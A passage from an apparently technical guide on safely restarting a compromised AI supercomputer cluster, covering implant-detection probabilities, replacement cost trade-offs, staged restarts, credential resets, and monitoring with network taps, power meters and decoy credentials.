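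| Chance before the checks | After one clean check | After two independent clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 17% | 4.2% |

Examiners should write down their starting figure before they see any results. Otherwise they may choose a low one because they want to restart the machine.

If each of the 127 servers has a 1.1% chance of being altered, the chance that at least one is altered depends on whether the adversary had a way to change every server at once. If the servers' chances are independent, it is about 75%. If the adversary would have altered all of them or none, and the checks would miss all of them or none, it is 1.1%.

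### From a probability to a choice

Suppose a server board has passed one check, leaving a 5% chance that it has been altered. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what an implant could do and what it would cost to remove the doubt. A new board costs $10,000, and a second, independent check costs $1,000. The owner can keep the board, replace it, or pay for the second check and replace the board only if that check raises an alarm.

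If an altered board would cause an average loss of $500,000, keeping a board that has a 5% chance of being altered has an expected cost of $25,000. Running the second check first reduces this to $6,875. The check costs $1,000, and its 8.75% chance of raising an alarm adds an average of $875 for new boards. The remaining $5,000 comes from the 1% chance that the board is altered and the check misses it.

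| Average loss if an altered board stays in use | Keep the board | Check again, replace on an alarm | Replace now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (public data) | $1,000 | $2,075 | $10,000 |
| $500,000 (confidential work) | $25,000 | $6,875 | $10,000 |
| $5 million (a valuable unreleased model) | $250,000 | $51,875 | $10,000 |

The cheapest choice is different in each row. A board with the same test results may be worth keeping for public research but worth replacing before it handles an unreleased model. A second check with the same blind spot is never worth buying, because it costs $1,000 and leaves the chance at 5%.

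The example assumes the new board is certain to be clean, which is too optimistic if the suspected adversary is a supplier. It also covers only one board at a time. If one altered board could expose the whole cluster, the owner should include that loss too, which will usually favour replacing the management servers' boards first.

### Restarting in stages

A staged restart brings up a few parts at a time, beginning with the management servers because they control the rest. Starting the whole machine at once would give an undetected implant access to every server and user.

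| Stage | What runs | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management network | Management servers and their BMCs, with no outside connection; computing nodes unplugged | Any attempt to contact an address that isn't on the approved list; any firmware hash that differs from the inventory |
| 2. A few nodes | Problems with known answers and published models, still in isolation | A missing attestation report; a repeated wrong answer; power use that the jobs don't explain |
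| 3. Wider service | More nodes in groups, then ordinary users, with limited outside connections | Any use of a decoy credential; an unexplained connection; the same unexplained fault on several servers |

The computing nodes stay unplugged during the first stage so that their BMCs can't start. In the second stage, operators should include at least one node from each purchase batch, since different batches may contain different parts.

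Riken will restart Fugaku only once countermeasures are in place, GameBusiness.jp reported. Operators also need to know what would make them stop a restart. They should write those conditions down beforehand and name someone who can stop the restart without asking permission, because users will be waiting by then and operators may find it easy to explain away a strange result.

When a condition is met, operators should disconnect the affected group and copy its memory before switching anything off. They should then return to the previous stage and stay there until they can explain what happened.

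#### New credentials at every stage

All passwords and keys from before the shutdown should stop working before the first stage begins. Some may need more than one reset. On many Windows networks, the krbtgt account signs the tickets that let users reach other systems. The network keeps that account's two latest passwords, so CISA advises resetting the password twice and letting the first change reach every server before making the second.

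For the first two stages, staff also need temporary credentials that give access to nothing else, so that an adversary gains little if an undetected implant records them. Operators can cancel these credentials before the third stage and issue permanent ones from a computer outside the cluster.

#### TSUBAME4's return in spring 2026

TSUBAME4, a supercomputer at the Institute of Science Tokyo, offers a small example of a staged return to service. Its operators suspended some services at about 14:50 on 30 April 2026 because of a security vulnerability. They reported no break-in, so they didn't have to look for implants. The institute's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026) lists when services came back.

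| Time | Service restored |
|---|---|
| 30 April, 16:05 | Browsing files through the web portal |
| 1 May, 10:00 | Login servers and the full web portal |
| 1 May, 10:30 onwards | Computing nodes, gradually |
| 1 May, 10:40 | Starting jobs that users had already submitted |
| 1 May, 13:30 | New reservations |
| 1 May, 16:15 | All computing nodes |

The process took just over 25 hours. Jobs running on TSUBAME4 continued throughout, so users didn't lose their work. Letting jobs continue would be unsafe after a known compromise, because a running job might contain the intruder's program. Osaka University's *Emergency Maintenance of SQUID and OCTOPUS* (2026) describes a stricter approach on the same two days. The university's operators warned that they would end all processes on the login servers and rerun interrupted jobs.

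Even this short interruption affected 37 reservations on TSUBAME4, and the operators had to arrange compensation. A restart after a compromise would normally take far longer, so operators should expect much more pressure to skip a stage.

Operators can also reopen a machine with some functions disabled. Osaka temporarily restricted certain encryption functions. Hokkaido University told users in May that five debugging and program-analysis tools were unavailable until a full fix arrived (*Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation*, 2026). Users of a restarted AI cluster could similarly work without remote access to its nodes for the first few months.

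### Watching from outside the machine

RESURGE interfered with scans and logs on the gateway, which is a good reason to monitor a restarted machine with equipment that the adversary never held. That equipment should send its records to a computer that the cluster's administrators can't log in to. If its alarms depended on the cluster's login system, an intruder in that system might be able to turn them off.

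A network tap is a device on a cable that copies all passing traffic to a separate recorder. An implant on a server can't edit that copy. Much of the traffic will be encrypted, but the recorder still shows which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent. A tap is most useful on a cluster with very few permitted destinations, since traffic to any other destination needs an explanation. It is less useful if an adversary imitates permitted traffic. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruders in the Barracuda case had used the type of temporary certificate that came with the appliances, probably to make their connections look normal.

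Operators can also limit how much data could leave before anyone notices. The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart and colleagues) calls for physically limiting the bandwidth out of the areas that hold the most valuable models, to prevent theft of a model even if other protections fail. At 100 kilobits a second, sending out a 140 GB model would take about 130 days, compared with 112 seconds on the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example. The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites, so that one faulty or dishonest supplier can't expose the traffic. An owner could do the same for monitoring by buying the taps from a different company than the network switches.

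Power meters show work that is missing from the scheduler's records. If four idle servers in a rack should draw 8 kilowatts, a meter with a 1% error can be off by 80 watts, so it would easily reveal a GPU secretly running at 700 watts. At full load the same rack might draw 40 kilowatts, and the error would rise to 400 watts, which could hide smaller jobs. A listening implant in a BMC might use a fraction of a watt, which a meter would almost certainly miss.

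A decoy credential is a password or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Operators leave it where an intruder would look, such as a user's home directory, and connect it to an account that has no privileges and triggers an alarm when someone tries to use it. A curious employee or a security scanner might set it off, but false alarms should otherwise be rare.

Decoys would suit a theft of stored keys like the one at Fugaku. If one key in ten had been a decoy, a thief who tried ten keys at random would have had about a 65% chance of trying at least one decoy. The operators should create the decoys after the shutdown, because the adversary may have recorded beforehand which accounts were genuine.

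Staff can also type a decoy password at the restarted machine's login screen. If somebody later tries that password on another system, it probably leaked from the login software. This can reveal the kind of password-recording module found in the Velvet Ant case, but only if the thief uses the passwords it collected.

### How long to watch

Suppose an implant acts once a year on average, at random times, and the monitoring detects every action. The chance of detecting the implant within *t* years is then 1 − e⁻ᵗ, or about 8% for 30 days. For a 95% chance, the operators would have to watch for about three years, or about six if the monitoring detected only half of the implant's actions.

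A quiet period therefore lowers the chance of a compromise very slowly. The table starts from the 5% chance that remained after one clean check and assumes the monitoring never misses an action.

| Quiet period | Chance that the server is altered |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 30 days | 4.6% |
| 1 year | 1.9% |
| 3 years | 0.3% |

A second, independent check lowered the same 5% to 1.1%, a reduction that would take about 19 months of quiet operation to match. An owner with a limited budget should usually spend it on another kind of check before a longer trial period.

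Watching many servers can shorten the wait if their implants act at different times. If 127 servers each had an implant that acted once a year, independently of the others, at least one would almost certainly act within 30 days. Watching more servers would not shorten the wait if all the implants were waiting for the same signal.

The calculation also assumes that the implant's trigger can reach the monitored machine. The first two stages of the restart take place in isolation, so they give almost no evidence about an implant that waits for an outside signal. Operators can learn more after they restore outside connections, but the implant could then do more harm. They can reduce that risk by opening one connection at a time and keeping valuable models off the machine until later.

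Real adversaries choose when to act. The group in the Barracuda case was most active just after the company announced its remedy. Another might ignore a month of test jobs and wait for an unreleased model to arrive. The taps, meters and decoys should therefore stay in place after the trial period, with extra staff watching when the first outside connection opens and when the first valuable model is loaded.
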